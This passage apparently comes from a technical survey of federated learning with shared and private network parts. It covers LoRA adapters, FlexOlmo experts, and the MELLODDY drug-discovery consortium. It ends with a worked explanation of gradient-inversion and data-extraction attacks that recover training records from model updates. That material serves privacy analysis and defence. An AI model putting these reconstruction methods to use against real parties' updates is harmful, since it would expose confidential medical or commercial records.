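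The text and speech results fit the rule about differences between parties. In the text task, two people may continue the same sentence differently, which favours private output layers. In the speech task, the readers differed in voice and accent but all read standard literary English, which favours private input layers.

The landmark results fit less well. The parties differed greatly in which landmarks they had photographed, and on average a party's training pictures covered only 25 of the 2,028. That is a difference in labels, yet adapters beat private output layers by almost ten points. Adapters also beat fully private models. Pillutla and colleagues explain that about 23% of the test pictures showed landmarks missing from the party's own training data, and that a model retrained on a few dozen pictures tends to lose its ability to recognize other landmarks. A private output layer may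 have the same problem. So the kind of difference between parties is a good first guide to where to cut, but the amount of data per party can matter more.

A small private part often gave most or all of the gain from a fully private model. For next-word prediction, adapters with 1.2% of the weights gave 72% of that gain, and a private output layer with 14% of the weights gave nearly 90%. On the two image tasks, adapters with about 12% of the weights matched or beat fully private models.

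Pillutla and colleagues also compared alternating updates, as in FedRep, with simultaneous updates, as in FedPer. Alternating updates did better in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and private part, but by only 0.02 to 0.40 points. The exception was next-word prediction with a private input layer, where simultaneous updates reached 24.81% and alternating updates 24.44%. Freezing the shared part and training only the private layer did better than either, at 24.96%.

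Their theory agrees with most of these results. When gradients contain little noise, alternating updates have a better convergence bound by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi$ measures how strongly a change in one part of the network affects the gradient of the other. They recommend alternating updates as the default but note that simultaneous updates lose little accuracy.

Personalisation raised every party's accuracy on its training data but lowered accuracy on new data for some parties, mostly those with few records. The averages do not show these losses. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and penalties on large weights, did not solve the problem.

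### Moving the cut in stages

Emrani and colleagues move the cut in stages rather than choosing a single one. They start with a fully shared network, and each later stage moves the cut one layer towards the input, making that layer private. With four stages, the last three layers end up private. By contrast, Jang and Choi's layer-by-layer schedule keeps the cut fixed.

Each additional private layer makes overfitting more likely, because a party must train it on only its own records. Emrani and colleagues therefore limit the rank of the private layers by replacing an $N \times M$ weight matrix with the product of an $N \times r$ matrix and an $r \times M$ matrix, where $r$ is small. This reduces the number of weights from $NM$ to $r(N+M)$. They choose the two smaller matrices using the singular value decomposition, which gives the closest rank-$r$ approximation to the original matrix.

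Every stage starts from the weights of the previous one and gives more importance to the records that earlier models predicted badly. The final prediction is a weighted sum of all the stages' predictions.

Emrani and colleagues compared this staged method with fixed cuts that left one, two or three layers private. In one setting, 100 parties each held 400 photographs from 20 of 100 classes. The fixed cuts reached 51.6% accuracy with one private layer, 47.2% with two and 45.0% with three. The staged method reached 57.6%, or 54.1% without its limit on rank. In all six of their settings, one private layer was the best fixed cut and three was the worst, so when each party had little data, making more layers private lowered accuracy unless the method also controlled the private part's size.

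Moving the cut may not have caused the whole improvement. The staged method combines the predictions of four models, which often helps by itself, while each fixed-cut result comes from one model. The extra importance given to badly predicted records does not clearly explain the gain, since removing it from a version with one private layer throughout raised accuracy in four of the six settings. The staged method was not always the most accurate. On handwritten letters it reached 89.0%, while Ditto, which gives each party a full private model and keeps it close to a shared one, reached 91.2%.

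Staging reduced the data that parties had to send. In the 100-class tests, the shared part shrank from 98.8% of the original weights to 83.8% and then 19.5% as more layers became private. But with staging, a prediction can require up to four passes through a network instead of one.

### Counting the weights

Emrani and colleagues also prove a bound that shows why private weights need more data than shared ones. It concerns the gap between the training error and the error that would be achievable with unlimited data. For $P$ parties with $n$ records each and a single stage, the main terms, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

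$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{shared}}}{P\,n} + \frac{C_{\text{private}}}{n}},$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of each part and grows roughly with its number of weights. As in the linear case, only the shared weights benefit from everyone's records. To keep the gap constant, $n$ must therefore grow in proportion to $C_{\text{shared}}/P + C_{\text{private}}$. Emrani and colleagues warn that such bounds can be too loose to give useful numbers for deep networks, but they do allow a rough comparison between cuts.

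The example in the table is a small network that sorts 28 × 28 pixel images into ten classes. It has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200 and 100 units, and ten outputs. Including one offset weight per unit, the three layers have 157,000, 20,100 and 1,010 weights. Ten parties train the network and store each weight in four bytes. The last column adds a tenth of the shared weights to all the private ones, as a relative measure of how much data each party needs.

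| Private part | Shared weights | Private weights | Traffic per round, each way | Private storage | Data index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178,110 | 0 | 712 KB | 0 KB | 17,811 |
| Two added normalisation layers | 178,110 | 600 | 712 KB | 2 KB | 18,411 |
| Last layer | 177,100 | 1,010 | 708 KB | 4 KB | 18,720 |
| Last two layers | 157,000 | 21,110 | 628 KB | 84 KB | 36,810 |
| Last two layers, second layer limited to rank 10 | 157,000 | 4,110 | 628 KB | 16 KB | 19,810 |
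| First layer | 21,110 | 157,000 | 84 KB | 628 KB | 159,111 |
| Everything | 0 | 178,110 | 0 KB | 712 KB | 178,110 |

Making the last layer private has almost no drawback, but it barely reduces traffic. A second private layer doubles the data index, though limiting that layer's rank removes most of the increase. A private first layer cuts traffic by 88%, but each party must still fit nearly as many weights alone as it would without taking part. These proportions depend on the network. In the drug companies' typical model, the first layer holds nearly all the weights, while in Emrani and colleagues' network for 100 classes, most of the weights were near the output.

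Private storage is what a party must keep between rounds. During training, the party needs memory for the whole network, wherever the network is cut. Some fully private methods need about twice as much because each party holds a complete private model and a complete shared one.

Privacy may also influence the choice, since gradients from different layers reveal different amounts about the records.

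### Sharing adapters on a frozen trunk

The parties may not need to train a trunk. If they trust the supplier of a large, public pretrained model, they can download it, freeze its weights and train only small additions. They then have to decide which additions to share.

The most common additions are low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. Let $W_0$ be a weight matrix of the public model, with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. LoRA leaves it unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices:

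$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $k$ and $d$. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and $r = 8$, the two matrices have 16,384 weights between them, compared with 1,048,576 in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the public model exactly as it was.

In federated training, the coordinator cannot average the two matrices separately, because the product of two averages is not the average of the products. If one party has $A = B = 1$ and another has $A = B = 3$, their changes are 1 and 9, which average to 5. Averaging $A$ and $B$ first gives 2 × 2 = 4. One remedy, FFA-LoRA, freezes $A$ at random values and shares only $B$, which makes the average exact but limits what the adapter can learn. According to *FedLoVA* (2026), *LoRA-FAIR* instead has the coordinator add a correction to the averaged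 matrices.

A third method, FedSA-LoRA, does not produce a single common change. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, have each party train both matrices, send only $A$ for averaging and keep $B$. Each adapted layer then resembles a common trunk with private heads, because $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers in the same way for everyone, and each party's $B$ turns those numbers into its own change to the layer's output. *Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that this avoids the averaging error. A milder mismatch remains, since each party fits its $B$ to its own $A$ and then receives the averaged $A$.

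Guo and colleagues argue that $A$ captures general knowledge and $B$ captures what is specific to a party. Their theoretical argument uses a linear model in which the ideal change to the weights is $\Delta$. With $A$ fixed, the best $B$ is

$$B^* = \Delta \, \Sigma A^\top (A \Sigma A^\top)^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top],$$

which depends on the party's inputs through $\Sigma$. With $B$ fixed, the best $A$ is $B^{-1}\Delta$, which does not. A low-rank $B$ is not square and so has no ordinary inverse, but a least-squares inverse leads to the same conclusion. A more serious limit is that the argument treats $\Delta$ as given. If parties need different changes, because they have different scanners or different labelling rules, the best $A$ differs between them too.

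Guo and colleagues trained adapters separately at three parties, using a language model with 355 million weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The parties' $A$ matrices ended up more alike than their $B$ matrices, and the $B$ matrices were less alike the more the parties' data differed. Part of the similarity in $A$ could come from a common random starting point. Guo and colleagues confirmed that training had changed $A$, but this does not rule out a lasting influence from that starting point.

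The accuracy results favour sharing $A$, though by small margins. Across six language-understanding tests with three parties, FedSA-LoRA averaged 90.43%, against 89.33% for sharing both matrices and 89.39% for FFA-LoRA. As the parties' data became more different, FedSA-LoRA's lead over sharing both matrices grew on two of three tasks and shrank slightly on the third. On school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-weight model, the three methods scored 46.63, 46.23 and 46.32, in the same order, but each score came from a single run, so the differences are weak evidence.

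The reduction in communication was larger. With FedSA-LoRA, each party sends about 390,000 values per round, half as many as when both matrices are shared. On the sentence task, it also reached a target accuracy in 91 rounds instead of 167, so each party sent about 35 million values in total instead of 130 million.

Two papers from 2026 develop the idea. *Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning* keeps the same division between $A$ and $B$ and adjusts the adapters' scaling factor to suit the number of parties and the rank. *FedLoVA* divides the adapters by position in the network. A transformer's attention layers have several weight matrices, including the query and value matrices, and *FedLoVA* averages only the adapters on the value matrices.

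### Separate experts beside a public model

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, do without training rounds altogether. Their system is a mixture of experts, a transformer in which several feed-forward networks, called experts, sit side by side in each layer. A router chooses a few of them for each token, a word or part of a word. Normally a developer trains the experts and the router together on pooled data. In FlexOlmo each party trains one expert by itself, as follows:

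1. The party downloads a public model and makes a second copy of its feed-forward networks.
2. It freezes the original model and trains only the copy, on its own data, with the original expert running beside it.
3. It also trains a vector that represents its kind of text. The router later compares each token with every party's vector to select experts.
4. It hands over the finished expert and the vector, and the developer adds them to the joint model.

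The frozen public model gives all the experts a common reference, so they work together although they never trained together. Three experts combined with the public model scored 46.7 on average with the full training recipe and 38.8 without training the experts to coordinate. The public model alone scored 36.9.

In the main test, Shi and colleagues used seven collections of text, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, to stand in for data that owners would not share. The public model had 7 billion weights and the combined model had 37 billion. The combined model averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of merging separately trained models. In the smaller test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 after further router tuning. A mixture of experts trained on pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice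 as much.

A party can later withdraw by having its expert removed. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Removal deletes all influence of the party's data only if the developer skipped the optional router tuning. That step adjusts every party's vector using public documents chosen for their similarity to the parties' private ones.

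In FlexOlmo, each party therefore keeps its data local but, unlike in the methods above, shares the part of the network it trained on them. Anyone who has the joint model has every party's expert and can try to make it repeat its training text.

Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document, generated ten continuations of 256 tokens, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original by edit distance. To check that the attack worked, they ran it on a model deliberately overfitted to a small dataset and extracted 60% of the documents.

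| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that had not trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo including the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained further on the mathematics data | 1.6% |

The 0.1% rate reflects chance successes, which occur because some openings have a predictable continuation. Shi and colleagues think the other rates are probably upper bounds for their collections, since the mathematics expert trained on its data three times and the other experts only once.

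The 0.7% rate for FlexOlmo may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Someone with the weights could bypass the router and send every token to the mathematics expert, and the rate would then probably be closer to 1.6%. Even 0.7% means about 70 of the 10,000 documents, which would be too many if they were medical records. Shi and colleagues recommend that a party with sensitive data train its expert with differential privacy before handing it over.

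## What did ten drug companies gain from sharing a trunk?

From 2019 to 2022, ten pharmaceutical companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, jointly trained a network in the MELLODDY project (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery). They shared the hidden layer and kept their output layers private. This suited their data because they could all describe molecules in the same way but had each measured different properties.

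### Assays as prediction tasks

A drug company tests its molecules in assays, laboratory experiments that each measure one effect, such as how strongly a molecule blocks a particular protein. In MELLODDY's main assays, the laboratory measured a molecule's effect at several concentrations and worked out which concentration produces half of the full effect. A regression model predicts this concentration, while a classification model predicts only whether the molecule is active, meaning that the concentration is below a threshold. Companies could set several thresholds per assay, so about 40,000 assays gave more than 100,000 classification tasks.

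Most molecules have gone through only a few assays. In a table with a row for every molecule and a column for every assay from all ten companies, the roughly 100 million main measurements would fill about one cell in 8,000. The companies wanted predictions for the empty cells, and especially for molecules their chemists had not yet made.

Oldenhof and colleagues explain that most of these data had no patent protection, so the companies treated them as trade secrets. Each company's list of assays was also sensitive, because it shows which proteins, and therefore which diseases, the company is working on. The companies would have had to compare these lists to merge similar assays. Merging would also have been technically difficult, because two assays on the same protein give different numbers unless the laboratories work in nearly the same way. Each assay therefore remained a separate task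 in its owner's private head.

### From fingerprint to prediction

The input, a list of 32,000 zeros and ones, is called a fingerprint of the molecule. The software identifies the fragments around each atom, out to a distance of three bonds. It converts each fragment into a position in the list and puts a one there. There are far more possible fragments than positions, so different fragments sometimes share a position. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former member of the project leader's staff, criticises the list as rather short. The consortium also tried three other kinds of fingerprint, but none had a clear advantage.

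The network itself came from SparseChem, a software library for data that consist mostly of zeros and gaps. A molecule switches on only a small fraction of the 32,000 inputs, so the software can add up the weights for those inputs and skip the rest. It treats gaps in the results in a similar way. If $M_p$ is the set of molecule–task pairs that company $p$ has measured, its loss is, up to a scale factor,

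$$L_p \propto \sum_{(i,t)\in M_p} a_t \, \ell(\hat{y}_{it}, y_{it}),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one result and $a_t$ is the weight of task $t$. An unmeasured pair adds nothing. A molecule with a single result still helps to train the trunk, through the one output that predicts that result.

The companies also had about two billion results from high-throughput screening, which tests very large numbers of molecules at a single concentration. They could add these as auxiliary tasks, which shaped the trunk during training but did not count in the evaluation.

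All ten companies sent a trunk update after every batch, and secure aggregation hid each company's contribution. The platform could give smaller companies more influence on the trunk, but the joint model did better when every data point counted equally.

### A shared head for commercial assays

Some assays are not secret. Contract laboratories sell standard safety panels, which check whether a molecule acts on proteins linked to side effects. When several companies buy the same test, their results measure the same thing and can train the same output.

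For such cases, the MELLODDY platform offered an optional catalogue head. Contributing companies train it jointly, as they do the trunk, and only they receive it. Suppose five companies each have 200 results from the same commercial assay. With a catalogue head, they would fit one set of output weights to all 1,000 results, instead of each fitting its own private head to 200. To do this, they have to agree on a list of shared tasks, and each has to send updates from an output layer outside the company.

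### Keeping test molecules apart

A fair test of a network with a common trunk uses molecules that none of the companies trained on. If one company reserves a molecule for testing while another trains on it, the trunk has already learned from it. Similar molecules cause a similar problem. Chemists make molecules in series that differ only slightly, so a model can score well on a familiar series and fail on a new one. But the companies could not compare their molecules, or even find out which ones were similar.

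Simm, Humbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, describe a solution that each company can carry out alone:

1. Convert each molecule to a standard written form, so that every company writes it identically.
2. Remove the side chains, then the outer rings, until about three rings remain. This core is the molecule's scaffold.
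3. Put the scaffold's written form through a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The companies can add a shared secret to the text so that outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.
4. Use the number to assign the scaffold, with all its molecules, to one of five groups.

Three groups are for training, one is for choosing settings and one is for the final test. Each scaffold falls into the same group at every company, although no company has revealed which scaffolds it holds.

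Simm and colleagues compared this method with three others on data from four of the companies and on ChEMBL, a public database. Clustering by overall similarity separated related molecules about as well, but doing it across companies would require computing on encrypted data, which is slow for millions of molecules. Grouping by 16 selected fingerprint entries was easy but left similar molecules on both sides of the split more often. Random assignment gave the highest scores, which confirmed that it makes models look better than they are.

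The scaffold method works less well for small assays. Among tasks with 100 to 999 molecules, 46% had fewer than five molecules in at least one group, too few for reliable scores, compared with 18% under random assignment. The method can also put two molecules with almost identical fingerprints on opposite sides of the split if their scaffolds differ.

### Scale, time and computing costs

The full dataset held more than 2.6 billion measurements, covering over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023, *MELLODDY*). In the third year, the companies carried out 219 training runs and spent $1.189 million on computing, or about $5,400 per run.

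One pass through the data took 1.7 to 8.1 hours when the companies divided it into 50 batches, and 2.8 to 12.9 hours with 80. Either way, each batch took roughly two to ten minutes. A run typically needed about 20 passes, so it lasted 1.5 to 11 days. Communication and memory were the main bottlenecks.

Many of these runs were for choosing settings. The companies first trained on 60% of the data, then retrained the best versions on 80% and tested them on the remaining 20%. They trained the final models on all the data, which left none for testing, so Oldenhof and colleagues could only assume that these models were better than the versions they had tested.

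### How large were the gains?

Each company compared the joint model with a SparseChem model that it had trained alone. Some assays are much easier to predict than others, so the consortium measured how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the joint model covered:

$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{s_{\text{joint}} - s_{\text{alone}}}{1 - s_{\text{alone}}},$$

where $s$ is a score with a maximum of 1. If a company's own model scores 0.70, it is 0.30 short of perfection. A gain of 4% covers 0.012 of that distance and raises the score to 0.712.

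| What the score measures | Typical gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: how well the model finds active molecules without including inactive ones (area under the precision–recall curve) | 4% | 0.70 to 0.712 |
| Regression: share of the variation in measured values that the model explains (R²) | 2% | 0.35 to 0.363 |
| Range: share of molecules for which the model can give a confident answer (conformal efficiency) | 10% | 50% to 55% |

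The starting values in the examples are illustrative.

The third measure comes from conformal prediction, a method that fixes a confidence level, such as 95%, and gives a definite answer only when it can meet that level. The measure needs no laboratory results, so a company can apply it to molecules it has never tested. An interim assessment in *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* found a median gain of 5.5%, and Oldenhof and colleagues later gave the typical gain as 10%.

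The confidence guarantee holds only if new molecules resemble those used to calibrate the method, which is doubtful when chemists explore unfamiliar kinds of molecules. *Paper comment* adds that most of the additional confident predictions were that a molecule would be inactive. Such predictions can save a company some tests, but they do not directly point to new drugs.

All ten companies improved on average, though not necessarily on every assay. For each task, the platform let a company use separate data to choose between its own model and the joint one.

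### Which assays gained most

The gains were markedly larger for safety panels and for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug). Assays for which companies were still collecting data also gained more than average.

The likely reason is that drug companies measure many of the same things in these areas. Almost any drug has to dissolve, reach the bloodstream and avoid harming the heart, whatever disease it treats. The person who led AstraZeneca's part in MELLODDY makes this argument in Apheris' *Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix*, saying that the gains were largest where the companies' assays and molecules were most alike, and that the amount of data mattered less. Apheris sells federated learning to drug companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the explanation fits how a common trunk works. A private head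 benefits from sharing only when other companies' tasks help train the features it uses.

Heyndrickx and colleagues found that more data continued to help, but by less and less, even when they counted the auxiliary results from screening and imaging. They called this a "saturating return" and did not report a point at which more data stopped helping.

### Was it worth the cost?

The computing bill was small for companies of this size. Split equally, the third-year total comes to about $119,000 each. But the whole project had an estimated budget of €18.4 million, of which the drug companies contributed €10 million, according to World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*.

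A rough calculation shows what a 4% gain might be worth. The classification score is approximately the share of recommended molecules that turn out to be active, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. A rise from 0.70 to 0.712 means 12 more active molecules for every 1,000 recommended molecules tested. A company that tested 100,000 such molecules in a year would avoid about 1,200 wasted tests. Per avoided test, its share of the third-year computing cost would be about $100, and its share of the companies' €10 million would be more than €800. Whether the gain is worth that cost depends on the price of the assay and how long the model stays useful.

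Supporters point out that small improvements add up over a large research programme. *Paper comment* argues that even slightly better rankings can change which molecules a project pursues, and notes that confident predictions increased by up to 20% for some tasks. Oldenhof and colleagues report that all ten companies saw benefits for pharmacokinetic assays and for assays still collecting data, and that all ten planned to use the models internally.

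Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, is less satisfied. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), he says the returns were sometimes unfair, because companies that supplied a lot of data got little back while smaller contributors gained more. Hospitals and farms that were short of data also benefited most from shared training. In MELLODDY this pattern is a commercial problem, because the largest contributor may be helping its competitors more than itself.

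Ola Engkvist, a computational chemist at AstraZeneca who took part in the project, questions the approach and suggests that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them, because existing collections cover too narrow a range of molecules. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project that does this for interactions between proteins and small molecules.

The case for MELLODDY would be stronger with evidence from actual drug projects. The published scores show that the joint models better predicted results withheld from training, but not how many experiments they saved or whether they led chemists to better molecules. *Paper comment* asks why the consortium did not measure enrichment, the increase in active molecules among those a model ranks highest. On the available evidence, the scientific gain was real but small, and most useful for tests that nearly every drug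 has to pass.

### What the successors share

Later projects have continued the collaboration, but most of those below share a whole model.

| Project | Companies | What the model predicts | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apheris ADMET Network | 5, with 2 more joining | Pharmacokinetics and toxicity of small molecules | Trunk only |
| Federated OpenFold3 | 5 | Structures of proteins with bound molecules | Whole model |
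| Lilly TuneLab | About 50 accepted by April 2026 | Pharmacokinetics, toxicity and antibody properties | Whole model |
| FAITE | 5 | Properties of biologic drugs | A global model, with no mention of private heads |

The ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity) Network is the closest successor to MELLODDY. Its members keep private heads because their assays differ and they do not want to force the results into a common format. The trunk treats a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds, and learns which features matter by passing information between neighbouring atoms, whereas MELLODDY's trunk relied on a fixed fingerprint. Apheris' *ADMET models you can trust on novel chemistry* reports over 960,000 measurements from 710 assays, about a hundredth of MELLODDY's main data. All five members had a positive median improvement.

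Apheris also runs a network for structural biology. In its first project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda each trained OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules bound to them, on their own structures. They then combined the parameters into one model, as Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* describes. The project did not use private heads, which would have had little purpose because the position of an atom means the same thing at every company.

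The companies used 20,167 private structures for training and 1,056 others for testing. The share of bound molecules that the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, according to Apheris' *Insights into the unknown*. This gain is over the public model, whereas MELLODDY's companies measured gains over models trained on their own data, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the joint model also outperformed every version trained on one company's structures alone. Four companies are now training a single shared model to predict how tightly molecules bind.

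Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025 to give smaller companies access to models trained on Lilly's research data. In return, members retrain the models on their own results. Revvity Signals' *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) describes how outside partners merge the retrained models into a new global model and send it back. Members must supply at least 1,000 results a year and show Lilly their experimental protocols so it can check whether the data are compatible. TuneLab can use a shared output layer because it asks for information that MELLODDY's companies refused to exchange.

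FAITE (Federated AI for Therapeutic Engineering) applies federated learning to biologics, drugs such as antibodies. AbbVie, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and UCB began a one-year pilot in November 2025. In its launch announcement, the FAITE Consortium (2025) describes federated learning as combining the members' updates into a global model. Faegre Drinker, an independent broker, collects information from the companies and gives them anonymised analyses to help plan the training, according to its own account, *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026). Marti Head of Amgen told Amsen that companies often generate biologics data using different assays and conditions. If the members cannot reconcile those differences, they will have the same reason as MELLODDY's companies to keep their heads separate.

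## What does a trunk update reveal when the head stays secret?

If the trunk begins with a fully connected layer and a party computes its update from a single record, the update reveals that record exactly, whatever the head is. Large batches, convolutional layers and long local training make records much harder to recover. A secret head protects the labels better than the records, but it does not hide them completely.

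Suppose an honest-but-curious coordinator sees one party's trunk update on its own, rather than only the sum of updates it would see under secure aggregation. It knows the trunk's weights because it sent them out, but it doesn't know the party's records, labels or head.

### Dividing one gradient by another

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input. Unit $i$ computes

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i ,$$

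where the bias $b_i$ is an adjustable offset. Write $\delta_i = \partial \ell / \partial z_i$ for the unit's error signal, the rate at which the loss on this record changes as $z_i$ increases. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial \ell / \partial W_{ij}}{\partial \ell / \partial b_i} = x_j .$$

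The head, the label and the loss function affect these gradients only through $\delta_i$, and $\delta_i$ cancels. The attacker needs only one unit with a nonzero error signal.

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and two units, with weights (0.5, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0.4) and zero biases. The secret record is (2, 0, 5) with label 4, and the loss is half the squared error. The units output 1 and 2. The table shows what the party would send with two different heads.

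| Secret head | Prediction | Bias gradients | Weight gradients, unit 1 | Weight gradients, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1 and 2 | (2, 0, 5) | (4, 0, 10) |
| (3, −1) | 1 | −9 and 3 | (−18, 0, −45) | (6, 0, 15) |

Dividing either unit's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives (2, 0, 5) in both rows.

Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, state the same formula as a lemma. They also require the bias itself to be non-zero, but the derivation needs only a non-zero bias gradient, as in the example. For a layer without biases, they find the error signal by working backwards from the label and the last layer, which an attacker without the head cannot do.

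Leaving out the biases protects the record very little. Each unit's weight gradients are the record multiplied by one unknown number, so an attacker would recover a photograph with the wrong brightness and contrast. The unknown number does not matter for the drug companies' fingerprints, which consist of zeros and ones, because every non-zero entry in the gradient marks a one.

The formula returns the input of whichever layer the attacker applies it to. If the fully connected layer comes later in the trunk, the attacker recovers the intermediate values that enter it but still has to work out which record produced them.

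### When several records share an update

A batch gradient is the average of the gradients of its records, so the ratio becomes a mixture. We can add a second record, (4, 6, 1) with label 5, to the example with the head (1, 2), and assume that the units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The second record gives $z$ values of 8 and −5.6, so the first unit outputs 8 and the second outputs 0. The prediction is 8, the error is 3, and the record's error signals are 3 and 0.

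The first unit's weight gradients are now ½ · [1 · (2, 0, 5) + 3 · (4, 6, 1)] = (7, 9, 4), and its bias gradient is ½ · (1 + 3) = 2. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (3.5, 4.5, 2), which is a quarter of the first record plus three quarters of the second. The second unit's weight gradients are (2, 0, 5) and its bias gradient is 1, so the same division gives exactly the first record, because only that record activated the unit.

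*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two outcomes for images. A unit that only one image activates returns a clean copy of it, and a unit that two images activate returns a blend. The blend can be hard to recognise. For example, if the two images have error signals of 1 and −0.9, the ratio is ten times the first image minus nine times the second.

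A mixture of records still helps an attacker narrow down what each record could be. In the example, the attacker knows the first record and one mixture of both, so the second record must lie on the line through those two points. In general, each unit's weight gradients are a weighted sum of the records in the batch. An attacker can therefore combine the gradients from all the units to learn a set of directions that the records span, even where no single unit isolates a record.

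Inputs made of zeros and ones are easier to separate. Suppose two molecules have error signals (1, 2) and (3, −1) at two units. Leaving out the factor of ½, the gradients attached to each fingerprint position can take only four values:

- (0, 0), if neither molecule has a one there;
- (1, 2), if only the first does;
- (3, −1), if only the second does;
- (4, 1), if both do.

An attacker who sees these values notices that one is the sum of two others, and the bias gradients, which are also (4, 1), confirm it. The attacker can then work out both fingerprints without knowing anything about the head. This fails if the two molecules have identical error signals, and it is much harder with larger batches. In the drug companies' project, 21 million molecules divided among ten companies and 50 batches come to about 42,000 molecules per company in each batch, so this simple attack would not have worked.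 A small company that trains on small batches would be much more exposed.

### Convolutions and local training

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image and use the same weights at every position. The gradient of a filter weight is therefore a sum over all positions, so even a single image behaves like a batch of overlapping patches. Chen and Campbell explain that because the weights are shared, the gradient no longer determines the input uniquely, and the simple ratio stops working.

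If a party trains locally by taking several ordinary gradient steps on a single record, the update still reveals that record. At the first layer, the error signal changes from step to step but the input does not, so the total change in the weights divided by the total change in the bias equals the record. If each step uses different records, the ratio is a mixture of all of them.

The choice of optimiser also affects what an update reveals. Adam, a widely used training method, rescales each weight's step separately, which destroys the ratio. But without further adjustments such as weight decay, weights attached to an input of zero still do not change, so the update still reveals a single fingerprint.

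### Searching for a record that fits

When division fails, an attacker can search. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) start from a random image and a random label and adjust both to reduce the squared distance between their gradient and the real one:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla \ell(x', y') - \nabla \ell(x, y) \rVert^2 .$$

When Zhu and colleagues tested small pictures of digits, objects and faces, the recovered images were almost identical to the originals. The networks had random, untrained weights, and a smoother function replaced the usual ReLU because the search needs second derivatives. For batches, they adjusted one image at a time, since a batch of $N$ images has $N!$ equally good orderings and a joint search converged too slowly.

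The attack matches the gradients of all layers and uses the whole network to compute them. An attacker who lacks the head cannot do that. It could invent a head and adjust its weights together with the image, but a simpler approach exists. For one record, the gradient of the trunk is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g, \qquad g = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h},$$

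where $h$ is the trunk's output. The head, the label and the loss appear only in $g$, which contains one number per trunk output. The attacker can therefore search for $x$ and $g$ and ignore the head altogether. For any candidate record the gradient is linear in $g$, so ordinary least squares gives the best $g$ immediately.

A rough count suggests that keeping the head secret adds little to the search for the images. *FedeCouple* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with about 106,400 trunk weights and 128 trunk outputs. Each image has 3,072 unknown pixel values, and the secret head adds 128 unknowns per image, or about 4%. If the trunk weights supplied 106,400 independent equations, they could determine at most 33 images when the head is secret and 34 when it is known.

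The count alone does not determine how hard the search is. An attacker who knows the head can compute the prediction for any candidate image, which links $g$ to the image. When the head is secret, the attacker lacks that link, and more wrong candidates may fit the gradient well. The link matters least for a single record when the trunk ends in a fully connected layer with biases, as this one does. The bias gradients then give the attacker the error signals directly, and the attacker can propagate them back through the rest of the trunk as if the head were known.

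### How much does a missing head handicap the attacker?

There is little direct evidence about what a trunk update reveals when the head stays secret. The attacker had the whole network in the tests by Zhu and colleagues and in the later tests described here, so their results can't isolate the effect of hiding the head.

The nearest substitute comes from *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which examined a stronger attack by Geiping and colleagues. That attack compares gradients by direction instead of distance and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It could reconstruct up to 100 small images, or one large one. Huang and colleagues noticed that it relied on two pieces of information a party need not share: the labels, and the mean and spread that batch normalisation computes inside the network for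 that batch.

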